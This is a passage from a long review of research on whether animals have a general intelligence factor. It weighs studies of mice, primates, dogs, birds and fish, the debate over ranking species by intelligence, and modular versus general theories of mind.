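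That heritability makes it less likely that the chimpanzees' scores were mostly noise, but it does not show that chimpanzees have a general mechanism. Sauce and Matzel use scurvy to illustrate the limits of heritability. People get scurvy partly because the human gene for making vitamin C is broken. Since it is broken in everyone, only diet determines who gets scurvy, so the disease's heritability is zero. Likewise, heritability would not reveal a mechanism that all chimpanzees share.

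Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012), in *A Modular Mind?*, analysed how 99 animals from seven species, including chimpanzees and long-tailed macaques, performed on 17 tasks. The tasks fell into four domains: inhibition, memory, following hidden food as cups swapped places, and choosing the cloth or string that would bring food closer. Task domain and species each explained 17 per cent of the variance. Differences between individuals of the same species explained very little, which Amici and colleagues take as evidence for partly separate modules.

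However, the design was poorly suited to detecting individual differences. Each animal had three trials on each memory task, and one or two on each task with moving cups. With three cups, an animal that guesses will be right a third of the time, so a single trial is little evidence that one chimpanzee is better than another. An average over a whole species is much less affected by chance, but differences between species bear on the ranking claim.

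The clearest negative result in primates comes from wild mouse lemurs. In *Linking cognition to ecology in wild sympatric mouse lemur species*, Henke-von der Malsburg, Kappeler and Fichtel (2021) found no general factor within either of the two species they studied. They caught 120 grey mouse lemurs and 34 of the rarer Madame Berthe's mouse lemurs in a Madagascan forest, tested them for a few nights on a battery of ten cognitive tests, and let them go. But many animals never came back to the traps, and only 20 grey and 9 Madame Berthe's mouse lemurs finished every test. Leaving out the longest series of tests, 76 grey and 19 Madame Berthe's mouse lemurs finished the rest.

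### Dogs

In *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues (2024) gave 129 dogs of many breeds seven tasks, such as getting treats out of a toy, finding the opening of a box that the experimenter kept turning, and remembering which of five pots held food. They retested many of the dogs months later. They excluded scores for following a pointing hand and for paying attention to a moving object because these changed too much between visits.

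Five of the remaining measures shared a factor that explained 30 per cent of the variance, or 28 per cent after adjusting for age. The measures also formed two groups, one for solving problems alone and one for learning from a person, which correlated at 0.47. In the 72 dogs retested within six months, a model with a general factor above the two groups fitted better than one without it.

The main weakness is that Bognár and colleagues dropped a sixth repeatable measure before calculating the 30 per cent, because it did not load on the general factor. They labelled this measure flexibility, and it came from a game in which dogs earned sausage for inventing new behaviour. Dropping measures that don't fit makes any factor look stronger, and this omission is especially awkward because flexibility is the main element in the usual definition of animal intelligence.

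### Birds, fish and bees

Bird studies have mostly used very small samples. In *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) trained 22 pigeons to peck a touchscreen in four tasks, which took each bird about 84 days. The pigeons learned which pictures went together, adjusted when the rewarded colour changed, remembered a colour for up to eight seconds, and pecked a target as fast as they could.

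Scores on the tasks were not all positively correlated. The strongest correlation, −0.49, was between speed and memory. The first two components explained 36 and 32 per cent of the variance, and some tasks loaded negatively on each.

Flaim and Blaisdell then left out the speed task. They had reason to doubt it, because in people decision time reliably correlates with g, and the pigeon task could not separate decision time from movement time. Without it, every measure loaded positively on a first component that explained 44 or 45 per cent of the variance. However, that analysis used only four measures, two of which came from the same memory task, and the picture task loaded at 0.25 or less. With 16 to 18 birds contributing to each correlation, the first component of four unrelated measures would explain about 39 per cent by chance. The older birds had also done many more experiments, so the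 effects of age and experience could not be separated. Flaim and Blaisdell call their analysis underpowered, and the title of their paper is stronger than the data justify.

*A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* compares pheasants' scores on several versions of what is meant to be the same task, learning which of two colours hides food. Apart from one pair of tasks, the scores were only weakly related, and only three of six correlations were statistically significant. If a pheasant's score on one version barely predicts its score on another, a single test of colour learning is a poor measure of its ability, and the correlation between that test and a maze test is even less informative. The paper also reviews three earlier searches for a general factor, most with fewer than 20 animals, in which 26 of the 45 correlations between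 tasks were below 0.25.

Hardly any test batteries include social tasks. In *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task*, Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues (2024) gave wild Australian magpies several physical tasks and one social task, in which they had to remember where they had seen another bird find food. The physical tasks grouped together, and the social task formed a separate component. One social task is too few to establish a social domain, but the result suggests that a general factor appears in some bird batteries partly because they leave out the tasks least likely to fit it.

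Fish and bees matter to this debate because they have small brains. In 2022 Aellen, Burkart and Bshary tested cleaner fish, reef fish that eat parasites off larger fish, and found no general factor. They proposed that g may need a brain above some minimum size. That would contradict Ramus, who expects g to result automatically from having a nervous system. Woodley of Menie and colleagues reanalysed the fish scores in 2023 and disputed the conclusion. Amici and colleagues cite a positive association between performance on different tasks in honeybees, whose brains are far smaller than those of cleaner fish. If that association is real, the minimum-size idea is wrong, but researchers dispute the bee data too.

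### Unreliable scores can hide a real correlation

An animal's score on a test depends partly on the day. Repeatability measures how far differences between animals persist when they take the test again. It is 1 if the differences stay exactly the same and around 0 if the second set of scores is unrelated to the first. Low repeatability shrinks correlations between tests in a predictable way:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

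where R₁ and R₂ are the repeatabilities of the two tests.

In the mouse lemurs, repeatability was 0.61 for how quickly they first got food out of a puzzle box, but 0.14 for errors on a test of self-control, in which they had to go round the side of a transparent cylinder to get food. Even if the same ability determined both scores, the correlation would be only √(0.61 × 0.14), or 0.29. For the time the lemurs took to pull in food on a string, the estimated repeatability was slightly below zero, so that test could not have correlated with anything. Henke-von der Malsburg and colleagues read their results as support for domain-specific abilities, but these tests could not have revealed a general factor even if one existed.

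In 2018, Cauchoix and colleagues collected 44 datasets on 25 species and estimated average repeatabilities between 0.15 and 0.28. If the tests behind Poirier's mean correlation of 0.185 had a repeatability of 0.28, the true correlation would be 0.185/0.28, or 0.66. If the repeatability were 0.5, roughly the minimum that Bognár and colleagues accepted for dogs, the true correlation would be 0.37, which is still within the range of about 0.33 to 0.56 that human test batteries imply. So the low average for animals may mostly reflect the difficulty of testing them reliably, and it does not show that their abilities are less closely connected than ours.

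Small samples limit negative findings in the same way. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.185, a researcher needs about 227 animals. With 22, the chance is about 13 per cent. A whole battery of tests provides more information than one pair, so the chance of detecting a general factor is somewhat better, but the failure to find one in 9 or 19 Madame Berthe's mouse lemurs is only weak evidence against it. Among these studies, only the mouse work has exceeded 227 animals, by pooling data from more than 250 across experiments.

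### Hunger, boldness and one kind of learning

Differences in motivation can make the average of 555 correlations positive. Random error can hide a correlation, but it can't produce that positive average. A hungrier pigeon may do better on every task rewarded with grain, and Flaim and Blaisdell used grain rewards for all their tasks, which they ran in the same box with the same screen. High repeatability doesn't rule out this explanation, because an animal that is always greedy or always timid will also get consistent scores.

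Researchers use the water maze to test spatial memory, but an analysis that Sauce and Matzel describe found that 49 per cent of the individual differences reflected a tendency to swim along the wall. Another 19 per cent reflected passivity, meaning slow swimming and floating, and only 13 per cent reflected memory. A timid mouse may therefore do badly both in the water maze and on other tasks for the same reasons, unrelated to memory.

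Bognár and colleagues tested whether curiosity could explain the links between dogs' scores on different cognitive tasks. Before the tasks, each dog had two minutes to explore a room full of objects, and later the experimenters measured its preference for a new toy over a familiar one. Both measures were related to the general factor, with coefficients of 0.47 and 0.46. But adding them to the model did not weaken the links between the tasks, as it should have if curiosity were producing them. This is reasonable evidence against curiosity as the explanation, but appetite for food and willingness to work with a stranger remain untested. Dogs with more training also had higher general scores, and training could plausibly teach a dog to cooperate in all the tests.

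Another possibility is that the tasks are too alike. Amici and colleagues complain that the tasks in mouse batteries are basically all spatial. That is an exaggeration for Matzel's battery, which includes tasks involving smells and fear, but it does rely heavily on mazes. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, another pheasant paper, raises the possibility that animal batteries mainly measure associative learning (learning that one thing predicts another), while people are more likely to work out a rule. If so, g in animals and g in people could look identical in a factor analysis but come from different processes.

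Results from simple associative tasks in people and animals give some support for this. Flaim and Blaisdell note that learning which cue brings food is related to the general factor (g) in mice and birds, but that an early study of children found no relation between IQ and learning which picture brought a reward. Harder versions, in which people learn several arbitrary word pairs, do correlate with g. Flaim and Blaisdell suggest that the simple task is harder for an animal that has never met anything like it than for people, who have had years of school. If so, the general factor could still be comparable across species, but nobody has yet tested this explanation by giving animals years of comparable practice.

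Matzel's reasoning tests are the best evidence against the associative account, because they measured what mice did after they had finished learning. There is no comparable evidence for any other species.

### When does a factor count as intelligence?

Burkart and colleagues want more evidence than positive correlations between tasks before they treat g as intelligence. g should predict reasoning and flexible behaviour on tasks outside the battery. It should be related to executive functions, such as working memory and inhibition, and to features of the brain, as it is in people. And it should not turn out to be motivation, temperament or general health.

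Mice come closest to meeting these conditions. Their general factor correlates with reasoning, working memory and attention, and with activity in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that people also use for working memory.

Dogs meet some of the conditions. About two weeks after the main battery, 59 of Bognár's dogs learned that a plate held food when it was on one side of the experimenter but not when it was on the other, and then had to learn the reverse. Dogs with higher general scores needed fewer trials to learn the first rule (a correlation of −0.42) and the reversal (−0.34). Reversal learning is a standard test of flexibility, so this partly makes up for the flexibility measure that failed to load. However, the general score fell with age only in dogs whose owners reported more health problems, so in older dogs it may partly measure health.

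In tamarins, the pattern of loadings gives some support to a single general ability, but it fits process overlap theory equally well. The three tasks with the highest loadings require the monkey to hold back an obvious response, such as reaching to where the food was last time. The task with the lowest loading, grabbing a swinging raisin, mostly requires coordination.

The pigeon factor has no outside validation yet, and neither does whatever weak factor the cleaner fish may have.

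### What happens when researchers change a mouse's working memory

To study what causes the general factor, Matzel's group has experimented on animals in ways that nobody could on people. They started with working memory. To tax it, they use two mazes, one black and one grey, each with eight arms that contain food. A mouse makes three choices in the black maze, then three in the grey one, and keeps alternating until it has found all the food. It has to remember which arms it has emptied in one maze while searching the other, and the same landmarks are visible from both, so the two memories interfere. Mice that had mastered each maze separately made many more errors when they had to alternate.

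Light, Kolata and colleagues (2010) found that working-memory training improved mice's overall performance across a battery of learning tasks (*Working Memory Training Promotes General Cognitive Abilities in Genetically Heterogeneous Mice*). In related experiments in the laboratory, the training also improved selective attention. Smith, Spiegler and colleagues report that aerobic exercise strengthened the benefit of the training (*Facilitation of the Cognitive Enhancing Effects of Working Memory Training*).

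Most human trials have found the opposite, including *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* (Thompson, Waskom and colleagues, 2013). Mice and people may simply differ, or their earlier experience may explain the difference in results. A laboratory mouse lives in a bare cage, and weeks of maze training may be the first demanding thing it has done, while a student in a human trial has had years of mental exercise. Some of the learning tests are also mazes, so part of the improvement may be ordinary transfer to similar tasks. The mouse result is better evidence that working memory and attention affect learning in mice than that training can raise general intelligence.

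The group then looked for a biological basis for this general ability. *A Dopaminergic Gene Cluster in the Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Performance* tested 60 mice and found a general factor that accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation in performance. It also compared the activity of some 25,000 genes in the mice's prefrontal cortex. At least nine genes were more active in the better performers, and three of those help cells respond to dopamine, a chemical messenger. A screen that large will turn up some differences by chance, so the finding needed a more direct test.

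Wass and colleagues injected mice with a drug that permanently disables a type of dopamine receptor called D1, then measured how fast new receptors appeared in the prefrontal cortex. After 24 hours, all the mice had few receptors. After three days, mice with higher general scores had replaced more of them, with a correlation of 0.57. After 12 days, the numbers were back to normal and had no relation to general ability. In a second experiment, mice that had just worked hard in the alternating mazes had more D1 receptors than mice that had only explored them. Wass and colleagues conclude that mice with higher general ability renew these receptors faster, and that the brain keeps a reserve for demanding work.

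The correlation of 0.57 is probably too high, because all 20 mice came from the top or bottom third of the group for general ability. Leaving out the middle exaggerates a correlation, just as comparing only very tall and very short people would exaggerate the link between height and weight. With only 20 mice, the confidence interval is also wide, from 0.14 to 0.82.

### Why Matzel doubts that there is one biological cause

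Matzel, Crawford and Sauce (2020) argue in *Déjà vu All Over Again* that no single thing lies behind the general factor, which Matzel had been finding in mice for nearly two decades. They were answering the psychologist David Geary, who had proposed that mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, explain differences in both intelligence and health. Geary's theory treats Spearman's "mental energy" as literal energy, and it is appealing because every mental process needs energy.

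Matzel and colleagues praise the theory for making testable predictions but consider it implausible. They see it as the latest of many attempts to trace general intelligence to one low-level property, and think it shares many of the earlier attempts' faults. They also think it fits badly with psychological and genetic findings about intelligence, and with how intelligence relates to health.

The mouse data give some reason to doubt that a single cause, such as a shortage of energy in every neuron, explains general learning ability. Such a shortage should affect learning about smells as well as learning a maze, but in the largest group Wass and colleagues tested, the maze had a loading of 0.78 on the general factor and the odour task only 0.21. An unreliable odour test could explain part of that gap. Experiments have also found several influences on the general score, including attention,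 working memory, exploration and dopamine signalling, and some of these change within weeks or even hours. Sauce and Matzel had already compared general ability to a trait influenced by a network of interacting causes. They left open whether better reasoning makes a mouse a better learner or whether both depend on an earlier cause.

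## Can species be ranked from less to more intelligent?

The oldest ranking of animals is the ladder of nature, or Great Chain of Being, which goes back to Aristotle. Psychologists still used it long after Darwin. In 1965 the American psychologist M. E. Bitterman sorted the ways goldfish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys learn into "fishlike" and "ratlike" patterns, and wrote of new abilities appearing "as we ascend the phyletic scale".

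William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell attacked this way of thinking in 1969. Evolution is a branching tree, with every living species at the tip of a branch. Goldfish and monkeys have been evolving for the same length of time since their lineages split. A goldfish is therefore not an earlier stage of a monkey, and a row of living species from fish to monkey does not show the steps by which intelligence evolved.

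The evolutionary tree doesn't rule out every ranking. Elephants and mice are both at the tips of branches, but we can still rank them by size. Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, accepts the criticism but thinks it reasonable to call one species more intelligent than another if it can solve a wider range of problems. The mistake is to assume that the less able species resembles the other's ancestors.

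*Anangenetic Theory in Comparative Psychology*, a reply to Campbell and Hodos, goes further and defends both the idea of improvement through evolution and a modified ladder of levels of complexity. Macphail explains that reading living species as stages in this way would be justified only if every lineage gained the same mental mechanisms in the same order, with each one depending on those before it. This is a strong assumption to make about animals as different as birds and monkeys.

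### Macphail's null hypothesis

In 1982, Macphail surveyed the experiments on vertebrates and found no convincing evidence that any non-human species is more intelligent than any other, in kind or in degree. He proposed that psychologists accept this "null hypothesis" until someone refutes it. In his view, humans are the one exception, because they have an innate device for acquiring language. When two non-human species perform differently, the cause may be what Bitterman called a contextual variable, such as hunger, eyesight, or having wings instead of hands.

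The goldfish is Macphail's main example. Rats that have been running for 256 food pellets slow down sharply when the reward drops to 16, and then run more slowly than rats that have only ever had 16. Goldfish that have been swimming for 40 worms do not slow down when the reward drops to 4. Bitterman concluded that rats form expectations and fish do not. But whether rats show the effect depends on their age, the type of reward and what the experimenter measures. Bitterman also later found that goldfish can associate a colour with the angle of a line, which is the kind of link between two stimuli that expectations require.

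Pigeons, too, did better in a later test. In a 1981 experiment, they did worse than rats in a maze with food at the end of each arm, and the experimenters attributed this to poor memory for places. Four years later, other researchers made small changes to the maze and the training, and their pigeons did as well as the rats had.

The hypothesis is hard to refute because only failures count against it, and a failure always has another possible explanation. Bitterman proposed repeating the experiment under many conditions, such as several levels of hunger, and inferring that an animal lacks an ability only if it fails in all of them. Few researchers have had the patience to do this, and even they can't test every condition because, as Macphail admitted, there is no finite list of contextual variables. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* is sympathetic to the hypothesis but concedes that it may be impossible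 to disprove.

Macphail's rule protects the hypothesis but also weakens it. The rule counts a single success under any conditions as full evidence of an ability and disregards any number of failures, so it will tend to make species look equal whether or not they are. It also ignores how much help the animal needed.

How well a species does on a test can depend on how it is trained. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020) reviews a task in which an animal sees a sample picture and then has to choose the one that matches it. An animal that has grasped the rule should be able to apply it to pictures it has never seen. Chimpanzees and monkeys do this readily, but early experiments found little sign of it in pigeons. Pigeons did it as well as monkeys once experimenters made them peck the sample 20 times before the choices appeared and trained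 them with three pictures instead of two. Two pictures can appear in only four arrangements, which a pigeon can memorise, while three can appear in twelve.

Colombo and Scarf conclude that Macphail was right to deny that species differ in kind of intelligence, but wrong to deny that they differ in degree. Monkeys learned the rule with only one response to the sample and two pictures, and Colombo and Scarf think the main difference in intelligence between species is how carefully the experimenter has to arrange the test. This seems a better reading of the pigeon results than Macphail's, because a bird that finds the rule only when memorising becomes too hard is less flexible than a monkey that finds it anyway, and so less intelligent by the usual definition.

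Other researchers think differences in kind remain too. *Arthropod Intelligence?* cites evidence that primates learn to sort pictures faster when the rule depends on a single feature than when attending to one feature doesn't help, but pigeons do not. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, use research on birds to argue that intelligence varies across species and that some animal behaviour involves more than associative learning.

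Comparing close relatives with nearly the same bodies and senses can limit the contextual variables. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) found that Sumatran orangutans solved problems better than Bornean orangutans living in similar zoo conditions. But the Sumatrans were also more cautious and less rough with the equipment. Macphail could call that a difference in temperament, while Forss and colleagues could answer that restraint is part of solving problems well.

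### Do the same primates lead on every kind of task?

If one species outperforms another in many unrelated situations, no single contextual variable is likely to explain all the results. Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, used this idea to look for a between-species factor in published experiments on primates. They collected 30 procedures covering nine kinds of problem, such as working food off a bent wire, pulling the right one of several crossed strings, and remembering where food is hidden. The animals came from 24 genera (groups of closely related species, such as the macaques).

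Deaner and colleagues ranked the genera within each procedure and assumed that each ranking reflected an underlying performance:

Zᵢⱼ = θᵢ + ηᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here Zᵢⱼ is how well genus i performs in procedure j, θᵢ is its general ability, and εᵢⱼ is error. The middle term, ηᵢ, is any extra advantage the genus has on that kind of problem, with a separate value for each of the nine kinds. If primates were a collection of specialists, these values should be large. None differed reliably from zero, and together they accounted for less than a seventh as much variation as the error did. A single ranking of the genera by general ability matched 194 of the 229 comparisons between pairs of genera, or 85 per cent.

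The great apes did better than every other group. Differences among the other groups were much less certain. Old World monkeys (those of Africa and Asia) did better than prosimians, such as lemurs and lorises, but that difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

The 85 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because Deaner and colleagues used a model that fitted the order to those same comparisons. If coin tosses had decided every comparison, the fitted order would still have matched more than half of them. Some of the samples were also tiny, and one memory procedure included only one chimpanzee, one gorilla and one orangutan. Deaner and colleagues also left out procedures in which no genus stood out. Their analysis is therefore good evidence that when primates differ, they tend to rank in a similar order across procedures, but it can't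 show how often they perform equally well.

Nearly all the tasks involve hands and eyes, so apes may have done better because of dexterity and eyesight rather than intelligence. Deaner and colleagues answer that many of the tasks only require an animal to uncover one of two food wells, which nearly all the animals mastered in practice. Differences appeared when something else changed, such as how long the animals had to remember the right well. Macaques also see about as well as apes, yet did worse on most procedures. No procedure involved smell or social problems, so the factor may be narrower than "general ability" suggests.

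### What can anecdotes show?

Experiments cover few species, so other researchers count new behaviours seen in the wild, which biologists call innovations. In 1921, people in Swaythling, near Southampton, saw blue tits opening milk bottles on doorsteps to drink the cream. In 1953, a young Japanese macaque began to wash sweet potatoes. Journals contain thousands of reports like these.

Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, searched more than 4,000 articles from a 75-year period for reports of innovation, learning from others, tool use and the extraction of hidden food, and added published records of deception. Across 62 primate species, all five measures were positively correlated with one another, with correlations from 0.51 to 0.74. The first principal component accounted for 65 per cent of the variance.

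Uneven research effort alone could produce this pattern, because heavily studied species have more reports of everything. In *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates*, Lefebvre (2013) reports that chimpanzees account for 60 per cent of all recorded primate innovations, and the great apes together for 75 per cent. Reader and colleagues therefore used the number of papers on each species to predict how many reports it should have, and scored the species by how far it was above or below that number. Lefebvre reports that after a correction of this kind, chimpanzees are still 4 standard deviations above the primate average for innovation and orangutans 3.5, but macaques drop out of the leading group.

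Anecdotes can also be biased by what observers expect, and counting papers can't fix that. An observer who expects chimpanzees to be clever may write up behaviour that would go unreported in a lemur. Reader and colleagues repeated the analysis without the great apes and got equivalent results. They also point out that if observers were overlooking clever lemurs, prosimians should have scored significantly below monkeys, which they did not.

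The best check on Reader's field scores is to compare them with laboratory results, because an animal's reputation for cleverness can't help it solve an experimental task. Across 18 genera, the field scores correlated at 0.6 with Deaner's experimental scores. The two methods have very different biases, so this agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

Shared ancestry is another problem, because it can make unrelated skills look connected. Suppose that an ancestor of the great apes became good at both using tools and deceiving others, for unrelated reasons, and that chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans all inherited both skills. Treating the three species as separate cases in a correlation would count one coincidence three times. This weakens the inference that the two skills are connected, but it doesn't make a ranking wrong, since the apes really would be better at both.

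Reader and colleagues corrected for ancestry, which Deaner and colleagues did not, by analysing the differences that arose after each split in the evolutionary tree instead of the scores themselves. The component's share of the variance fell from 65 to 53 per cent. For five measures, that corresponds to a drop in the average correlation from about 0.56 to 0.41. The correlation with the laboratory results fell to about 0.48. So ancestry explains some of the pattern, but far from all of it.

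The high scores occur on separate branches of the evolutionary tree rather than increasing steadily towards humans. They appear in great apes, baboons, macaques and capuchins. Capuchins, which are South American monkeys, have been evolving separately from the other three groups for more than 40 million years.

Birds show a similar scatter. Lefebvre's laboratory has collected more than 2,300 bird innovations, and crows and ravens score over eight standard deviations above the average genus for innovation, after adjusting for research effort. Groups of birds that innovate more also use tools more, and in seven families, innovation was associated with doing better at reversal learning, in which an animal must unlearn a rule. But there are fewer than 100 reports of wild birds learning feeding techniques from each other, so the evidence for a general factor in birds depends mostly on innovation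 and tool use.

This evidence is easy to overstate. Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014), in *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, say that the great majority of primate studies have confirmed a general intelligence factor. But their list combines studies that support different claims. Deaner's compares genera, while that of Banerjee and colleagues compares individual cotton-top tamarins, all of one species. Lefebvre also cites the seven-species comparison by Amici and colleagues, which found partly separate abilities, as evidence against a general factor.

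A general factor across species doesn't establish a general mechanism either. Reader and colleagues accept that separate modules could have evolved together, and that spatial memory, on which they had no data, might vary independently. They suspect that general processes exist alongside specialised ones. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* criticises the whole approach for assuming that one general capacity varies by degree across the tree of life and that very different brains have arrived at the same solutions.

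### Is a bigger brain a better one?

If species differ in a general ability, brain size is the obvious thing to compare it with. Reader and colleagues found that primate scores shared 55 per cent of their variance with the volume of the neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain, but only 19 per cent after the correction for ancestry. When they used the ratio of neocortex to the rest of the brain, the figures were 35 per cent before the correction and 27 per cent after it. But a different way of adjusting for the rest of the brain gave 1 and 3 per cent.

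That sensitivity is worrying because researchers have so many measures to choose from. Lefebvre counts up to 26 in the primate literature, and some of them are bound to correlate with almost anything. In birds, brain size relative to body size explains about 13 per cent of the differences between families in technical innovation. Absolute brain size does not predict innovation in birds, because ostriches, emus and turkeys have big brains but rarely innovate.

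In the largest direct experiment, species with larger brains tended to do better, and absolute brain volume predicted scores better than volume relative to body size. For *The evolution of self-control* (2014), Evan MacLean and colleagues in many laboratories tested 36 species, mostly primates and birds. One test was the transparent cylinder also used with the wild mouse lemurs. In the other, an animal that had found food in one container watched the food move to another, and then had to search the new container instead of the old one.

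However, a later experiment found that ravens, jackdaws and New Caledonian crows do about as well as great apes on the cylinder test, though their brains are many times smaller. Neuron counts may explain part of the result, since songbird and parrot brains contain about twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same size. Both of MacLean's tests measure one ability, self-control, so even a perfect correlation with brain size would not have shown that species with bigger brains are better at everything.

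### Giving different species the same battery

In 2007 Herrmann and colleagues compared 106 chimpanzees with 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. Some of the 16 tasks were physical, such as following hidden food, comparing quantities and using a tool. Others were social, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze. The children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, and both did better than the orangutans. On the social tasks, the children did much better than either ape species.

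Herrmann and colleagues took this as evidence against the idea that humans simply have more general ability than apes. If that were the whole difference, the children should have been ahead on everything. They argued instead that humans have evolved special social skills for learning from a group. The inference is fair for two-year-olds, but the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and a ten-year-old child would surely beat them on the physical tasks too. The social tasks also required the apes to read the behaviour of a human, which gave the children an advantage. The results show that children get ahead on social tasks first, but not how much of adult humans' lead over apes comes from a general ability.

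Other researchers have since given the battery to long-tailed macaques and olive baboons, which scored largely comparably to the apes. This seems to contradict Deaner's finding that great apes perform best. The choice of tasks may explain the discrepancy, since Deaner and colleagues kept only procedures that found differences between some of the genera, while the battery includes tasks on which all species might do equally well or equally badly.

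For *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) adapted the battery for beaks and gave it to eight hand-raised ravens at four, eight, twelve and sixteen months of age. The ravens' skills were fully developed by four months. Their performance was very similar to that of adult chimpanzees and orangutans on quantities, causes, social learning, communication and understanding others' intentions, though these similarities do not include spatial tasks.

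This is a striking result for a bird, but eight ravens, one of which dropped out, are weak evidence for "very similar" performance. Comparing eight birds with 106 chimpanzees gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about one standard deviation or larger, so ravens could be noticeably worse or better than chimpanzees without the difference showing up. The people who tested the ravens had also raised them by hand, which probably helped the birds on the social tasks. Pika and colleagues suggest that how an animal grows up may play a crucial role, and they call for test batteries less centred on human skills.

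Testing more animals from more species requires many laboratories to work together. The ManyPrimates project reported the biggest such comparison in 2022, with 421 primates of 41 species. Each animal saw food go under one of several cups and had to remember which one after a delay. Apes did better than Old World monkeys, which did better than South American monkeys and prosimians. This order agrees well with Deaner's, but the study again tested only one ability.

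The jumping spider Portia, which hunts other spiders, shows why a single impressive skill is little help in ranking species by intelligence. In experiments by Robert Jackson and colleagues, a Portia on a platform could see two routes, only one of which led to prey. To reach the start of either route, it had to climb down and walk, often out of sight of the prey and sometimes away from it. The spiders chose the right route more often than they would have by chance.

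Portia uses detours to hunt, so its ability to take them might be specific to hunting. The ability therefore doesn't justify placing Portia near the primates, even though detours are one of Deaner's nine kinds of problem. Studying a skill that an animal uses in its natural life, however closely, won't show whether the animal can solve problems in general. Macphail's advice is to test it on arbitrary tasks unlike anything in its natural life, and this applies even if you reject the null hypothesis.

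### How far apart do two species have to be?

The comparisons agree on large differences between species but disagree on small ones, and Reader's figures show why. If the component explains 65 per cent of the variance, it correlates with a typical measure at about 0.81. The remaining 35 per cent is specific to each measure and can reverse the order of two species with similar scores on the component.

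Reader and colleagues report average scores of 1.55 standard deviations for apes, −0.02 for Old World monkeys, −0.26 for South American monkeys and −0.48 for prosimians. If the scores follow a bell curve, we can estimate how often a species with one group's average score would beat a species with another's on a single measure.

| Comparison | Gap on the factor | Chance that the first leads on a given measure |
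|---|---|---|
| Ape and prosimian | 2.03 | 97% |
| Ape and Old World monkey | 1.57 | 93% |
| Old World monkey and prosimian | 0.46 | 67% |
| Old World and South American monkey | 0.24 | 59% |

Apes should therefore do better than lemurs on almost any task that separates primate species, and they do in Deaner's experiments, Reader's field reports and the ManyPrimates memory test. The order of the two groups of monkeys is not much more predictable than chance. Species also vary a lot within these groups. Capuchins, for example, score far above most other South American monkeys.

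The great apes are too close in intelligence to rank. In Herrmann's data, chimpanzees did better than orangutans on physical tasks. But in Deaner's data, the orangutan came first at every delay in a test of remembering hidden food, though the test included only one orangutan and one chimpanzee.

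## Are minds built from specialised mechanisms or from a general learner?

Apes may score higher than lemurs on tests because they have a better general learner, or because many separate mechanisms improved in the same lineage. Researchers can't easily distinguish these explanations from test scores alone, so they also study how animals learn and how their brains develop.

### Fodor's modules

Fodor's 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind* is mainly about perception and language. He thought the systems that turn light and sound into recognisable objects and words tend to share nine properties.

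| Property | What it means |
|---|---|
| Encapsulation | The system cannot draw on everything the person knows |
| Domain specificity | It handles only one kind of input, such as speech |
| Mandatory operation | You can't choose to hear your own language as mere noise |
| Speed | It works fast, because there is nothing to decide |
| Shallow output | It delivers a simple result, such as a shape, without background knowledge |
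| Limited access | The rest of the mind receives the result but not the steps that led to it |
| Fixed neural architecture | It has its own dedicated circuits |
| Characteristic breakdown | Damage to it causes specific, recognisable deficits |
| Characteristic development | It matures in much the same way in everyone |

A system could count as a module without having all nine features in full. Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021) show in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* that, by Fodor's own wording, encapsulation was the essential one. Encapsulation is useful because an animal that saw only what it expected would miss an unexpected predator.

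Fodor thought only part of the mind works like this. Deciding what to believe may draw on anything a person knows, as when a detective solves a murder by remembering the time of high tide. Fodor assigned such thinking to "central systems" that are not encapsulated, and doubted anyone could explain how they work.

### The argument that the whole mind is modular

Evolutionary psychologists extended the idea of specialised mechanisms to reasoning and decisions. In *Origins of domain specificity*, Cosmides and Tooby (1994) argue that different problems usually need different solutions, so a specialised mechanism for each will outperform one general mechanism. Vervet monkeys, for example, have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. A vervet should climb a tree to escape a leopard, but look up or dive into a bush to escape an eagle, so it would not know how to respond to a single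 all-purpose alarm.

Cosmides and Tooby also make the stronger claim that a mind with only general mechanisms could not have survived. One reason they give is that trial-and-error learning requires some signal of success, and what counts as success differs between problems. For example, a woman is more likely to pass on her genes if she helps her brother but avoids sex with him. A general rule about how to treat brothers would get one of these wrong.

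Another reason is that nobody can observe some of the necessary facts in a single lifetime. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that natural selection favours helping a relative when C < rB, where C is the cost to the helper's own reproduction, B is the benefit to the relative's, and r is how closely the two are related (½ for full siblings). If a woman's help is worth 10 to her full brother, she should accept a cost of up to 5. By the same logic, her brother should want her to help at any cost up to 20, and their mother at any cost up to 10. The woman can't observe the right answer, and her family has reasons to teach her a wrong one. Natural selection can still build in the right tendency, because over many generations women who have it leave more descendants.

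The third reason is combinatorial explosion. An animal that can do ten things at each of ten steps has ten billion possible sequences to consider, but only 1,024 if it considers just two sensible actions at each step. Cosmides and Tooby argue that a truly general system has no knowledge with which to narrow the options, so it could never decide in time. A closely related difficulty is the frame problem. Before an animal can solve a problem, it has to work out which of the many things it knows are relevant, and checking them all would take too long.

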